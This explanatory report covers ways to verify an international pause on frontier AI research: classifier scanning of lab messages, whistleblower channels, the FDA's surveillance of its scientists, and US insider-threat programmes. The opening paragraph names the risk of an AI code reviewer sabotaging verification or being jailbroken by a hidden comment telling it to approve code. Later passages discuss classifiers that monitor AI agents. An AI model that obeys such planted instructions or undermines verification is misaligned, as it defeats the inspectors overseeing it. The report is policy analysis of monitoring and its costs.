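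A weakness of Scher's approach is that it depends entirely on the software. Inspectors would have to be sure that the right review took place every time, and that the AI doing it was competent, was not trying to sabotage verification and could not be jailbroken (tricked into ignoring its instructions). A researcher might, for example, hide a comment in the code telling the reviewing model to approve it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated that AI systems able to do confidential work of this kind were one to four years away. They cautioned that a model capable enough for the task might not be trustworthy. Scher still listed these problems in 2026.

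Whole-Lab Inspection would still rely partly on the classifier. At the hypothetical laboratory with 300,000 messages a day, spending ten seconds on each message would take about 830 hours a day, which would require more than a hundred full-time inspectors even without reviewing any code. Choussat and Khoja expect inspectors to direct AI agents to look for possible violations, and suggest using either the company's own agents or trusted outside ones. If inspectors used the company's agents, the company would control the tool used to inspect it.

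Their inspectors could, however, check what the software had missed. Scher's arrangement would also need some human checking, because the only way to find out how many violations a classifier overlooks is to have someone read a sample of the messages it did not flag. People would therefore read some innocent messages by design. An agreement could keep the sample small and random and remove the names, which would be far less intrusive than an open archive.

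The cost of monitoring could determine how long a halt lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that cooperate as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, leaving less time to respond. In one worked example, which is illustrative and not a forecast, cooperation is sustainable until month 18.9, and halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8. If governments count exposed secrets as a cost, the model implies that narrower access is better, provided it still deters cheating.

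Both approaches monitor declared laboratories, so they would miss undeclared projects. Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge. Choussat and Khoja would look for them by comparing chip makers' sales records with declared computing, then checking satellite images and electricity use. That might expose a large facility but would do little to find eight chips in an office. Most of the surveillance would therefore fall on the staff of law-abiding companies, while the people most determined to break the rules would work elsewhere.

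Scher offers a partial answer that does not require monitoring messages. A hidden team that found a better method would eventually want to use it on a large cluster, and most large clusters would be under inspection. Inspectors could review the code for each training run there and check it for methods not known before the halt. This would catch forbidden research when it was used, except in a secret data centre big enough to do its own training.

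### When does a message describe forbidden research?

Suppose the hypothetical laboratory has stopped its frontier work and now develops medical AI, which the draft treaty permits. One of its researchers writes to a colleague, "The new schedule gets the same loss in half the steps. Try it on the big model?" The schedule controls how quickly a model changes during training, and the loss measures its errors, so she has found a way to train a model to the same level of error with half the computation.

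Article VIII restricts improvements in training general-purpose AI that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or "dramatically reduce" the computing required. It permits research for particular applications if that research does not advance general abilities. (The draft divides restricted research into work that governments would monitor and work they would ban. Scher uses the term only for banned work, as this account does.)

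A lexicon would be useless here, since permitted research uses the words "schedule", "loss" and "steps" just as often. A language model could interpret the message but would lack most of the facts needed to judge it. The schedule may come from a paper published before the halt. The "big model" may only read X-rays, although the same schedule might work just as well on a general-purpose system. Halving the computing may not be "dramatic", since the historical trend was a threefold reduction every year. No one can be sure that the saving would hold at a larger scale without running the experiment that the treaty might forbid.

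The message alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether she has broken the rules, and software set to be cautious would flag it. Suppose 2% of the laboratory's messages, or 6,000 a day, discuss training methods, and the software wrongly flags 5% of those. That would produce 300 false alarms a day, as many as the filter in the earlier example, but all would involve the people who train models. If there are 200 of them, each would have an average of 1.5 innocent messages flagged a day. If a real violation produced one flagged message a day, it would be one of 301 flags.

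A better classifier would remove some of these errors, but not the ones caused by the definition. If two experts who know all the facts disagree about whether a halving is dramatic, the software has no correct answer to learn. Inspectors could also abuse the ambiguity. For example, a rival state could read the rule broadly to delay a competitor's medical product.

The draft would have a Research Controls division interpret the boundary between permitted and forbidden research, answer researchers' questions and revise the definitions as conditions change. Clear rulings would reduce false alarms over time. But if messages are stored, inspectors could search old ones for research that was forbidden only after they were sent, so an agreement would need to rule that out.

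Scher's list includes a mechanism that would make a much better trigger. High-risk organisations would register their research plans in advance for the authorities to approve or reject. Software could then compare each experiment with the registered plans and flag any that did not match. No one would need to scan the researcher's message. If she tried the schedule on an unregistered model, the job log would show it, and an inspector could ask her why. Scher admits that it is difficult to predict where research will lead, so the authorities would still approve some dangerous plans and reject some harmless ones. They would, however, make these decisions openly, based on documents submitted for their review.

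### Asking people instead of reading their messages

Whistleblowing and interviews are further alternatives, which Scher and Thiergart rated as highly feasible and less than a year from use. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work better than anything else on the list for finding secret projects.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three use equipment in or around chips, and the other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence activities. The idea is that large groups struggle to keep secrets. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini listed 1,254.

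If each member of a team of *n* people would independently report a violation with probability *p*, the chance of at least one report is:

chance of a report = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each person had a 1% chance of reporting a violation (*p* = 1%), at least one report would come from a team of 287 about 94% of the time, and from a team of five about 5% of the time. Assuming that people report independently favors the method, because a violator would choose loyal people and tell each of them as little as possible. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of these layers unclear for that reason. They also designed their scheme for projects that use thousands of chips for months, not for a few people using eight chips.

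An employer that searches its archive after a leak could also search it for anyone who had contacted inspectors. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that companies regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building that the inspectors have secured. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that a long conversation would not give a whistleblower away. Staff could compare their employer's declarations with what they knew of their own work. The two sides would agree beforehand on what inspectors could ask, and a company could ask its staff whether inspectors had pressed them for trade secrets.

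The draft treaty would void non-disclosure agreements that prevent such reports, ban retaliation, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher also suggests financial rewards, citing an American securities programme that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Interviews and whistleblowing let a researcher decide what to say, at least in principle, and do not intrude on her private conversations. They can fail if everyone involved lies, but message scanning fails in much the same circumstances, since a loyal, well-organised group can also agree to write nothing down. For a large laboratory, combining these methods with reviews of training code would probably reveal most of what an archive of staff chat would. The case for adding the archive is stronger for small teams inside declared companies, because these teams have few potential whistleblowers.

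Intelligence gathering is like the other two only in that it depends on what people know. A researcher whose calls are intercepted by a foreign agency has not agreed to it and will probably never know. An agreement that exempted her work messages from monitoring would not stop the agency from collecting them.

### When AI systems do the research

Methods that rely on people will become less effective as AI systems take over more of the work. If five people and a large number of AI agents can do what once took 287 people, there will be fewer potential whistleblowers and fewer researchers to interview. AI systems are also easy to copy, and Scher notes that small ones can run on consumer hardware, where inspectors would struggle to find them.

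The same change makes some monitoring easier to justify. Scher argues that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people. One mechanism on the list would run classifiers on all inputs and outputs of the models on inspected chips, to detect models doing forbidden research. An agent that edits code and launches experiments has no personal life to expose, and inspectors could learn more about the research from its logs than from its supervisor's email.

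But those logs also record what people type. A researcher may tell an agent that she needs the results early because of a hospital appointment, or ask it to help her answer an unpleasant message from her manager. If the agent reads a Slack channel to understand a task, its log may contain messages from colleagues who never used the agent. Scher's classifier would explicitly cover users' prompts, so a rule allowing inspectors to monitor only AI systems could still give them much of the staff's correspondence.

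Laboratories could reduce this intrusion by recording an AI agent's actions separately from its conversations. Inspectors would scan the code the agent ran and the jobs it started, and would read the researcher's prompts only if one of those actions looked forbidden. The prompts would sometimes be essential evidence, since they show whether the researcher asked for the forbidden experiment or the agent began it on its own.

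Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of training AI systems that work as engineers to refuse forbidden work and report anyone who asks for it. They point out that a violator could remove that training, although whoever removed it could also become a whistleblower. This approach could make an outside classifier unnecessary, but researchers would work all day with an AI trained to report them if they asked for forbidden work.

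## The US Food and Drug Administration's monitoring of five scientists

Plans to limit monitoring usually assume that someone can separate the relevant messages from the rest. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, tried to do this when it monitored five of its own scientists, whom it suspected of leaking companies' secrets, between April 2010 and October 2011. It gave the people monitoring their computers a short list of search terms, but the software recorded everything on the scientists' screens, including their messages to Congress, lawyers and journalists.

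Two official inquiries reported on the case in 2014. The inspector general of the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), produced the *Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Computer Monitoring of Certain Employees*. Congressional staff working for Representative Darrell Issa and Senator Charles Grassley wrote the House Oversight Committee's *Limitless Surveillance at the FDA*. The two reports agree on most of the facts but not on how serious the agency's failings were.

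### A leak and a quick decision

The five scientists worked at the Center for Devices and Radiological Health, which reviews medical devices before they go on sale. Under a fast procedure called 510(k), a manufacturer only has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. From 2007, scientists at the centre complained that managers were approving unsafe devices for detecting breast and colon cancer, and that reviewers who objected feared retaliation. They took their complaints to Congress and, in January 2009, to President-elect Obama's transition team.

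Newspapers then began to quote internal documents. On 28 March 2010 The New York Times described an application from General Electric (GE) to use CT scans to screen for colon cancer, citing scores of agency documents and quoting Robert Smith, a medical officer at the centre. In April GE's lawyers complained that the law barred the centre from revealing even that the application existed.

Smith was the obvious suspect because the article named him and an audit after an earlier disclosure had concluded that he was the only person who had opened certain files without a valid reason. Managers also suspected him of ghostwriting reviews for colleagues.

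The centre's managers discussed GE's letter on 21 April, and a contractor installed monitoring software on Smith's laptop the next day. The HHS Office of Inspector General found no sign that anyone had considered a different response. Nobody wrote down an authorisation, and officials later disagreed about who had given it. The FDA's chief information officer, Lori Davis, thought the request from the centre's executive officer, Ruth McKee, was the authorisation. "Ruth said, 'Can you?' And we said, 'Yes, we can,'" she testified. But the centre's director, Jeffrey Shuren, told congressional staff that Davis had authorised the monitoring.

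### How the software worked

The agency used two programs. One of them, Spector, took a screenshot every few seconds and logged every keystroke, including passwords. It captured personal Gmail and Yahoo messages as well as official email, and recorded drafts as the scientists typed them. SpectorSoft sold the program to employers and parents for $99.95 a copy, or $2,875 for 25 computers, so cost did little to discourage its use.

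The second program, EnCase, copied the contents of disks over the network. Investigators mostly used it to recover files they had noticed in screenshots, such as email attachments. It also copied personal memory sticks plugged into FDA computers. House Oversight Committee staff found that investigators had used it to reconstruct files the owner had deleted before plugging the stick in.

The inspector general found no evidence that anyone had opened the keystroke logs or used a password to enter a private email account. The only contractor who could provide access to the logs said nobody had asked him for it. But the agency still held its employees' passwords, which the congressional staff said included those for online banking.

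Spector was also a poor way to find the source of the March article, because it recorded only activity after it was installed. The contractor who led the work told the inspector general that past leaks usually leave no evidence, since people send them through personal webmail. One of his colleagues testified that they could have searched old messages on the FDA's servers, but as far as he knew nobody did. Such a search might have found nothing, but it would have covered the period when the leak occurred, as OpenAI's reported searches after leaks do.

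### Search terms that a person had to apply

McKee gave the contractors a one-page list of search terms. It listed "colonography", the use of CT scans to examine the colon, and "K followed by a string of numbers", the format of the reference number on every 510(k) application. It also named six employees for whom Smith might have written reviews.

Spector recorded the scientists' screens whether or not these search terms appeared, so the list did not work as a trigger. The inspector general's main technical finding was that staff could not set the program to capture only relevant material. Instead, they looked through tens of thousands of screenshots by hand and picked out those that seemed to match. At one screenshot every five seconds, two working weeks of continuous use would produce about 57,600. The search terms determined which screenshots the contractors passed on, but did not limit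 what the people sorting them could see.

The contractors gave the screenshots they selected to Mary Pastel, an official with expertise in medical devices, who looked for trade secrets and other confidential information leaving the agency. She listed the likely cases for the agency's public disclosure specialists to check. They could correct mistakes about what was confidential, but by then at least two people had seen the message.

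Language models can read text in images, so they could now do the first sorting of screenshots. SpectorSoft was already advertising instant alerts for chosen keywords in 2012. Either method could reduce the number of innocent screenshots people saw, but the recording would be just as broad.

The terms were also a problem because the same words would appear in a leak of trade secrets, a routine review and a legally protected complaint. Reviewers of 510(k) applications use K-numbers in their ordinary work, and a scientist warning Congress about a device would naturally identify it by name or number. To tell these messages apart, someone would have to know who was receiving each one and why, and might have to read all of it.

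The inspector general found no evidence that the agency had used Spector specifically to target messages to Congress or the media. Spector captured those messages because it captured everything. This counts strongly in the agency's favour on motive, but it also means that good intentions would not have kept the messages out of the collection.

### From one scientist to a list of "actors"

The agency installed Spector on the computer of a second scientist, Paul Hardy, on 24 May 2010, and on those of three more on 30 June. The inspector general attributed the expansion partly to what investigators had found on Smith's computer, including his email contacts with others. McKee's page had already listed all four as colleagues for whom Smith might have ghostwritten.

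By then the agency had received two warnings. On 23 April, the day after the first installation, its criminal investigators advised referring the matter to the inspector general because Smith was involved in ongoing whistleblower cases. On 18 May, six days before Hardy's monitoring began, the inspector general's office declined to act, noting that the referral lacked evidence of a crime and that the disclosures raised whistleblower issues.

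The contractors also listed the people with whom the scientists corresponded. Their interim report of 3 June listed Smith, Hardy and a former employee as "primary" subjects and the other three scientists as "secondary" ones. People outside the agency were "ancillary" subjects if they had communicated at all about the matters covered by the search terms, so an outsider could become a subject of the investigation by discussing colon scans with an FDA scientist. Journalists had their own category, "media outlet".

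Lichtblau and Shane (2012) revealed the extent of the list in The New York Times, in a story that also appeared in Truthout as *In Vast Effort, FDA Spied on Emails of Its Own Scientists*. The list had 21 names, about half of them from outside the agency, according to Shane in WUSF's *FDA Monitors Scientists' Critical Emails*. Number 14 was Chris Van Hollen, then a Democratic congressman from Maryland, and number 13 was one of his aides. The list also included a Senate committee employee and a staff member of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group.

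The agency saw these people's messages because they were writing to someone it was monitoring. It did not put software on their own computers. The FDA told the reporters that it had never targeted outsiders, but suspected them of receiving confidential information.

Still, the investigation had expanded well beyond the past leak of GE's documents to include future press coverage. According to Lichtblau and Shane, investigators used the first intercepted emails to find new "actors" and keywords. When officials learned that Hardy might talk to the television programme *Frontline*, they ordered a search for anything else on the subject.

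### What the agency found

The monitoring did not identify who had given GE's documents to The New York Times. When congressional staff asked Shuren whether the agency had ever proved that Smith gave confidential information to the press, he answered, "Not to my recollection." McKee testified that Hardy was found to have made disclosures only to Congress.

However, the agency found other disclosures that it considered improper. Shuren reported that Smith had sent confidential information about devices under review to a former FDA scientist. In March and April 2011, the centre also wrote to companies apologising that an employee had emailed their confidential information to unauthorised people the previous summer. The Justice Department declined to prosecute anyone. The inspector general's office closed its own investigation in November 2010, leaving the agency to deal with the alleged misconduct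 administratively.

Four of the five scientists lost their positions, at least for a time. The agency put Smith on leave on 7 July 2010, and his appointment expired at the end of the month. It did not renew another scientist's appointment that November. In December it gave a third scientist notice of removal for releasing information, though it temporarily reappointed her in 2012. Hardy, an officer in the uniformed Public Health Service, went on paid leave in May 2011 and lost his commission in October. The fifth scientist still worked at the centre in 2014.

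The scientists regarded the dismissals as retaliation, and some of the timing supports them. The intercepted emails had shown that several of them were preparing a complaint to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals against federal whistleblowers. Soon afterwards, before they had filed it, the agency let Smith and another scientist go. But managers had tried to end Smith's contract two years earlier, and Shuren described a "toxic" office in which people were afraid to speak up and reviews stalled. That history could also explain Smith's departure, though not why the agency needed to watch his screen.

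### Consent by logging on

Each time the scientists logged on, they had to press "OK" on a banner stating that anyone using the system consented to the agency monitoring, recording and reading the system's data. The banner also stated, in capitals, "THERE IS NO RIGHT OF PRIVACY IN THIS SYSTEM."

The inspector general accepted that the banner had given notice and that courts had allowed such notices to remove a government employee's expectation of privacy. Even so, a prudent agency would make sure that a search met the constitutional test for workplace searches, which requires it to be justified at the start and reasonable in scope. Lawyers also needed to consider whether the banner satisfied the consent exception in wiretapping law. And they had to check that the surveillance would not amount to illegal retaliation against whistleblowers, because consenting to monitoring does not mean consenting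 to punishment for what it reveals.

No lawyer appears to have answered these questions before the monitoring began. The only written legal analysis the inspector general received was a draft memo, last revised on 8 July 2010, after the agency had started monitoring all five scientists. Nobody finished the memo, and it did not cover every relevant law or every scientist.

Without legal advice, the reviewers seem to have relied on the banner to decide what they could read. Pastel told congressional staff that the communications were on government computers, and that yearly training had taught employees that the agency could monitor anything on those computers. McKee said she "thought monitoring was fair game". One contractor testified that nobody had given him legal guidance or asked him to limit the surveillance. He said he "might say something" if he saw a message to someone's personal lawyer.

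The FDA later replaced the banner. The old version allowed monitoring "for the purpose of protecting the rights and property of the FDA". The new one allows it "for any lawful government purpose" and explicitly covers storage devices attached to the network. In congressional testimony, the agency's chief operating officer dated the change to about 30 August 2010, two months after monitoring of the last three scientists had begun. Davis recalled that the change came before any of the monitoring, but the inspector general's account supports the later date because it reproduces the old wording as the banner in use. If the later date is right, the agency copied Smith's memory sticks before its banner mentioned attached devices.

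Neither version could obtain consent from Van Hollen, the journalists or the scientists' lawyers, who never logged on to an FDA computer.

### The agency's defence

Walter Harris, the FDA's chief operating officer, defended the agency's right to monitor its systems. In *Monitoring FDA Personnel's Use of Agency Information Technology Systems*, Harris (2014) explained that manufacturers have to tell the FDA how their products work and what they contain, and might share less if they could not trust it with their secrets. Federal law also makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorisation.

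Harris's main example was Cheng Yi Liang, an FDA chemist who used unpublished information about drug approvals to trade shares between 2006 and 2011. A court sentenced Liang to five years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $3.7 million. The case shows that employees can cause serious harm with confidential data. But Liang got much of the information from an internal database and traded through accounts in other people's names, so database logs and trading records would be a more natural place to look for such abuse than a scientist's letters to Congress.

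Harris said little about the surveillance itself because the scientists' lawsuit was still in progress. In 2012 the agency had answered the charge of spying on Congress by telling Lichtblau and Shane that it collected the emails "without regard to the identity of the individuals" with whom the scientists corresponded. This answer also confirmed that the agency had not tried to exclude people whose messages the law might protect.

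### Where the two 2014 reports differ

The inspector general thought the agency had good reason to worry about leaks, since newspapers had cited both its documents and its scientists. The main failing was that managers chose highly intrusive software without considering with lawyers whether it was appropriate and how to use it lawfully. The inspector general took no position on whether the surveillance was legal because the courts were still considering that.

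The congressional staff went further, concluding that the agency had broken the law wherever it monitored messages to Congress or the Office of Special Counsel. They also thought the officials appeared to have retaliated. In their view, it did not matter whether the scientists were right about the devices, because the law protects disclosures made in good faith.

Each set of investigators had a connection to the case. Some of the captured messages were to or from Grassley's staff, and both legislators had an interest in protecting what employees tell Congress. The inspector general's office was part of the same department as the FDA and had investigated the scientists at the agency's request. It also lacked two important accounts because Davis declined an interview and the scientists' lawyer did not respond to its requests.

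The evidence supports the inspector general's conclusion that the monitoring did not target Congress, since McKee's search terms mentioned no legislator or congressional office. Whether it targeted contact with journalists is less clear. The contractors' cover memo of 3 June listed an allegation that Smith had talked to the press about "HIS concerns over the FDA's approval process", and singled out a New York Times reporter. By that description, the contractors were looking for criticism of the agency as well as stolen secrets.

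The congressional staff's legal conclusion is harder to assess because it depends on whether capturing a protected message by accident counts as interfering with it. Their practical objection is stronger because, even if the first capture was an accident, the agency kept monitoring after its contractors had reported what they were collecting. Shuren said that limiting the monitoring after it had picked up messages to Congress "just didn't dawn on me".

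### 80,000 pages on a public website

In May 2012 the material became public by mistake. The FDA had asked an HHS office to have the surveillance records converted to PDF and printed. That office hired Quality Associates, a document company, which put about 80,000 pages on a public website. The pages included confidential letters to Congress, messages to lawyers, drafts of legal complaints and personal emails.

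HHS and its contractor blamed each other. HHS said it had told the company that the documents were sensitive, while the company said it had followed its client's instructions. The congressional staff doubted HHS's account because the FDA had not marked the documents as confidential. HHS had also ticked boxes on the order form stating that the documents contained no personal or sensitive information, but later said this was a clerical error.

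Accounts differ on how long the pages were accessible. According to the congressional staff, the company uploaded them on 3 May and removed them on 9 May. Lichtblau and Shane reported that the pages came down only in July, after The New York Times asked about them. One of the monitored researchers had found them by chance while searching online for negative publicity that might affect job applications.

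The files also contained hundreds of confidential documents about imaging devices. The agency had started the monitoring to protect manufacturers' secrets, but it gathered many of these documents in one place, and the contractor then exposed them. Restricting who could read flagged messages would not have prevented this, because the contractor posted the entire collection. The agency could have limited the damage only by collecting less, deleting what it did not need or protecting the archive better.

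### A lawsuit without a ruling on the surveillance

Six current and former FDA scientists and doctors, including Smith and Hardy, sued in September 2011. In *Hardy v. Hamburg* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed all their claims without deciding whether the surveillance was legal. Judge Reggie Walton called the allegations "troubling" if true, but ruled that the court lacked jurisdiction, mostly because federal employees must first take complaints of retaliation through administrative channels. The dismissal was without prejudice, so it did not bar them from suing again.

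Walton did decide one question that was new to that court, which was whether surveillance can count as a "personnel action" under whistleblower law. The law forbids certain personnel actions against employees who report wrongdoing, and does not list surveillance among them. He concluded that the kind of surveillance the scientists alleged was best understood as a disciplinary or corrective action, which is on the list. Under that reasoning, a federal employee can complain about retaliatory monitoring even if it never leads to dismissal. But the ruling also defeated most of the scientists' claims, because it sent the scientists back to the administrative process.

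Hardy was a uniformed officer of the Public Health Service, and whistleblower law did not cover such officers when the agency dismissed him. Congress extended the law to them in July 2012.

### New rules on monitoring

The case changed the rules. In August 2012 the FDA's commissioner prohibited new installations of software like Spector without written approval from the chief counsel or a delegate. HHS issued a department-wide policy in June 2013, and the FDA issued an interim policy that September. Senior officials now had to authorise monitoring in writing, after legal review, and explain the factual basis for it. According to Harris, requests also had to identify the least invasive method and go to a committee with members from the legal, technology and personnel offices.

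These requirements address many of the failings in Smith's case. A committee would probably have asked why a program that recorded future activity was the best way to investigate a past leak. The inspector general was satisfied that the interim policy met all the recommendations in the 2014 review.

The congressional staff were not, because officials could still capture and read protected messages. The policy says monitoring may not "target" communications with Congress, the Office of Special Counsel, law enforcement, union officials or private lawyers. But the inspector general had found no evidence of such targeting in 2010, so this rule alone would not have kept Van Hollen's messages out of the screenshots. Under the department's policy, investigators who inadvertently collect protected messages also need permission from its lawyers to share them, but the person sorting the screenshots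 still sees them.

The congressional staff wanted the FDA to filter out protected messages so that it neither kept nor shared them. For ordinary email, software could exclude known addresses at Congress and the Office of Special Counsel before anyone read the messages. Filtering screenshots would be much harder, because they might show a draft with no recipient. A list of outside addresses would also miss some legal advice. Smith was a licensed lawyer and, according to the scientists' complaint, was advising several colleagues on their case, so messages between two FDA reviewers could have been confidential legal correspondence.

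Other parts of the department have since adopted similar rules. The Indian Health Service, for example, has a manual chapter on monitoring individual employees, with sections on limiting the scope of monitoring and on "Sensitive Communications". It is less clear what permanent rules the FDA has. The public index in FDA's *General Administration, Volume III* lists no guide to monitoring staff computers, but it is incomplete. According to an archived copy of FDA's *Staff Manual Guides*, employees can see the full list on the agency's intranet, and others must request unlisted guides under the Freedom of Information Act.

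## Insider-threat monitoring of people with security clearances

The US government has a permanent system for monitoring people who work on classified networks, with written rules, signed agreements and a formal role for lawyers. Security specialists who want to protect AI laboratories from foreign spies often start from this system. The FDA, by contrast, arranged its surveillance of Robert Smith in a day, without a written authorisation or a finished legal opinion.

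### The 2011 order and its standards

President Obama signed *Executive Order 13587* on 7 October 2011, the year after Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of classified documents and gave them to WikiLeaks. The order requires every agency that operates or uses classified computer networks to run a programme for detecting and preventing insider threats, and it covers contractors as well as officials. It also set up the National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF), under the attorney general and the director of national intelligence, and gave it a year to write minimum standards for the whole executive branch.

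Obama's *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012), issued with a presidential memorandum in November, requires agencies to monitor employees' use of classified networks, analyse information about possible threats in one place, train staff to recognise warning signs, and protect everyone's privacy and civil liberties. There are 26 standards, and the National Insider Threat Task Force has assessed the progress of more than 97 departments and agencies towards meeting them.

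Activities under the order "shall not seek to deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. Like the FDA's later rule against "targeting" letters to Congress, this clause restricts only the purpose of the monitoring. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so an employee who suspects retaliation has to rely on other laws.

### How agencies set triggers

NITTF's guide defines user activity monitoring as the ability to record what an individual does "at any time, on any device accessing U.S. Government information". The software must be able to record keystrokes, screens and messages, and to track a document after someone renames or moves it. Some agencies can watch a user's screen almost live while investigating an alert.

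Agencies also keep audit logs, which are much less intrusive. These show when people logged on, which files they opened or deleted, what they printed, what they copied to a removable drive and whether an administrator used special privileges after hours. NITTF accepts that careful analysis of these logs can do much of what user activity monitoring does, but does not consider them an adequate substitute because they lack the keystrokes, screenshots and file contents that help an analyst understand an alert. So agencies record the text of messages partly to interpret alerts triggered by something other than text.

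The programme's own staff set the triggers. An analyst might ask for an alert whenever someone copies more than 200 files to a removable drive at night. If the night shift's routine backups kept setting it off, she could compare each person with colleagues in the same job instead of using a fixed number. NITTF advises programmes to keep triggers rationally related to insider threats, have lawyers confirm that they are legal, and use statistics to remove the ones that collect nothing useful.

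Triggers are kept secret even from the technicians who install the software. Administrators usually have the widest access to an agency's data, and NITTF wants programmes to monitor them more closely than other users.

### From an alert to an investigation

Alerts go to a central insider-threat office, usually called a hub. An analyst there checks whether the alert is genuine and tries to find out what the person was doing. If the matter passes a threshold set by the agency, the hub's staff or trained investigators open a preliminary inquiry. The agency must tell the FBI immediately if there are signs that classified information may have reached a foreign power. It can pass lesser problems to its security office, personnel department, inspector general or staff counselling service.

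Analysts can look beyond the flagged activity to security files, polygraph reports, foreign travel records and financial disclosures. The National Insider Threat Task Force's list of useful personnel records also includes performance reviews, complaints about lateness, deductions from pay, mental health records and equal opportunity complaints. An inquiry into an employee can therefore include a discrimination complaint that the employee made.

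The hub can also use the same records to clear people. An employee who suddenly starts opening unfamiliar files may have changed jobs, which her personnel file would show. But like any second check, this requires the hub to look further into her life.

Some sensitive files require a special request. At several agencies, if the head of the employee assistance programme, which offers staff counselling, refuses to hand over information, a more senior official decides whether to release it. Staff who know this may hesitate to ask for help with a drinking problem or a divorce.

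NITTF advises agencies to tell staff that these programmes are meant to monitor anomalous behaviour, "not to monitor people". This advice is hard to reconcile with NITTF's own definition, which describes recording an individual's actions at any time.

### Lawyers, privacy officers and the signed agreement

Insider-threat programmes must consult their agency's lawyers and its privacy and civil liberties officials, restrict access to the recordings, and undergo compliance reviews. At the FDA, such requirements would have forced someone to ask about whistleblower law before a contractor installed the software on Smith's laptop.

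Most of the stronger safeguards in NITTF's guide are recommended but not required. They include higher standards for collecting more sensitive information and the deletion of such information after a fixed period if nobody has linked it to a threat. NITTF also suggests that agencies consider requiring human review wherever a decision could harm an employee. In some programmes, supervisors or outsiders check what the analysts have been looking at.

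All this oversight takes place inside the government. NITTF wants reviewers to come from outside the insider-threat programme, and some agencies review each other's programmes. Employees can check very little themselves. Privacy law requires agencies to publish a notice describing the records they keep on individuals, but several have exempted their insider-threat records from some disclosures.

Employees must consent to monitoring to have access to classified information. ODNI (2021), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists the signed agreement and log-on banner described earlier among its standards for monitoring. An employee who refuses to sign can expect to lose her access, and with it most jobs that need a clearance. Lawyers help word the agreement so that it will withstand legal scrutiny. Signing it helps the agency use its recordings as evidence, but doesn't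 give the employee any say in what the software records.

### The same system in an AI laboratory

The Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security engineers, is adapting parts of this system for AI companies. It published the first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) in March 2026. Security Level 5 is the highest of five levels that RAND proposed for protecting model weights. A laboratory at that level could plausibly withstand an operation by a leading intelligence service with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. Security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

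The draft would give every position one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access at the lowest to custody of model weights at the highest. Monitoring at the bottom two levels would consist of periodic criminal checks and account audits. It would grow more intrusive with each level above that, up to "intensive monitoring of compartmented system interactions" for the custodians of model weights. The task force leaves the exact techniques and trigger thresholds to a separate document.

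Everyone, even at the lowest level, would have to acknowledge the monitoring in writing, and sign again at least once a year and whenever their level changed. People at higher levels would also have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those at the top level would have to accept restrictions after leaving the company.

This is narrower than the government's practice on classified networks, where it records the full text of everyone's email and chat. The phrase "system interactions" suggests monitoring what custodians do with the protected machines, which is closer to a behaviour trigger than to a search of their conversations. Monitoring fewer people also produces fewer false alarms. If the test that wrongly flagged 30 people at the invented laboratory were applied only to 50 custodians, it would flag an innocent one about every other time it was run.

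For model weights, the draft also relies on measures that don't require watching anyone's messages. Two people would have to authorise critical operations, and a physical limit on bandwidth would slow any attempt to copy the weights out of their enclave. For example, a two-terabyte model contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so sending it through a link limited to a million bits a second would take about 185 days. These figures are illustrative because the draft has not set the limit.

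The same link would carry a 20-kilobyte note about a training method in less than a fifth of a second. The draft includes valuable research among the assets to protect, and RAND has a similar five-level scale for research insights. But far more people know how a model was trained than can access its weights. To protect ideas as thoroughly as weights, a laboratory would have to put many ordinary researchers on the higher levels, and would lose much of the advantage of concentrating on a few custodians.

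AI companies also lack the government's legal powers. Thiergart and colleagues list the feasibility of monitoring in states with strict laws as an open question, and name Illinois and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. They also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. The government may start to provide that help. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed "assisting with personnel vetting" among the ways to do so.

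Even with government help, a laboratory's monitoring would differ from the government's in two ways. First, classified documents carry markings that software can look for, but a researcher's remark about a learning rate has no such marking. Second, federal employees can report wrongdoing to an inspector general, and a laboratory that copied the monitoring without setting up a comparable channel would leave out that safeguard.

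### Insiders hidden in real records

NITTF's guide explains how to handle alerts but gives no figures for how many turn out to be correct. The best public evidence comes from an experiment funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (2013), by Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, describes the experiment and its system, PRODIGAL.

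The researchers tested PRODIGAL, a system for detecting insider threats, on two months of monitoring records from a real company, where about 5,500 people performed roughly 5.5 million recorded actions a day. An independent team invented malicious insiders and inserted their activity into the records for PRODIGAL to find. The system calculated more than 100 measures of what people did on their computers and used several methods to detect suspicious patterns. Some methods searched for known scenarios of insider crime, while others searched for statistical outliers, odd sequences of actions or changes in how people and files were connected.

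The best methods for detecting the invented insiders scored up to 0.979 on a standard measure called the area under the curve. At that score, a randomly chosen malicious case ranks above a randomly chosen innocent one 97.9% of the time. But a company has many more innocent people than malicious ones. If the same score applied to a ranking of all 5,500 employees, an average of about 115 innocent people (2.1%) would rank above a given insider.

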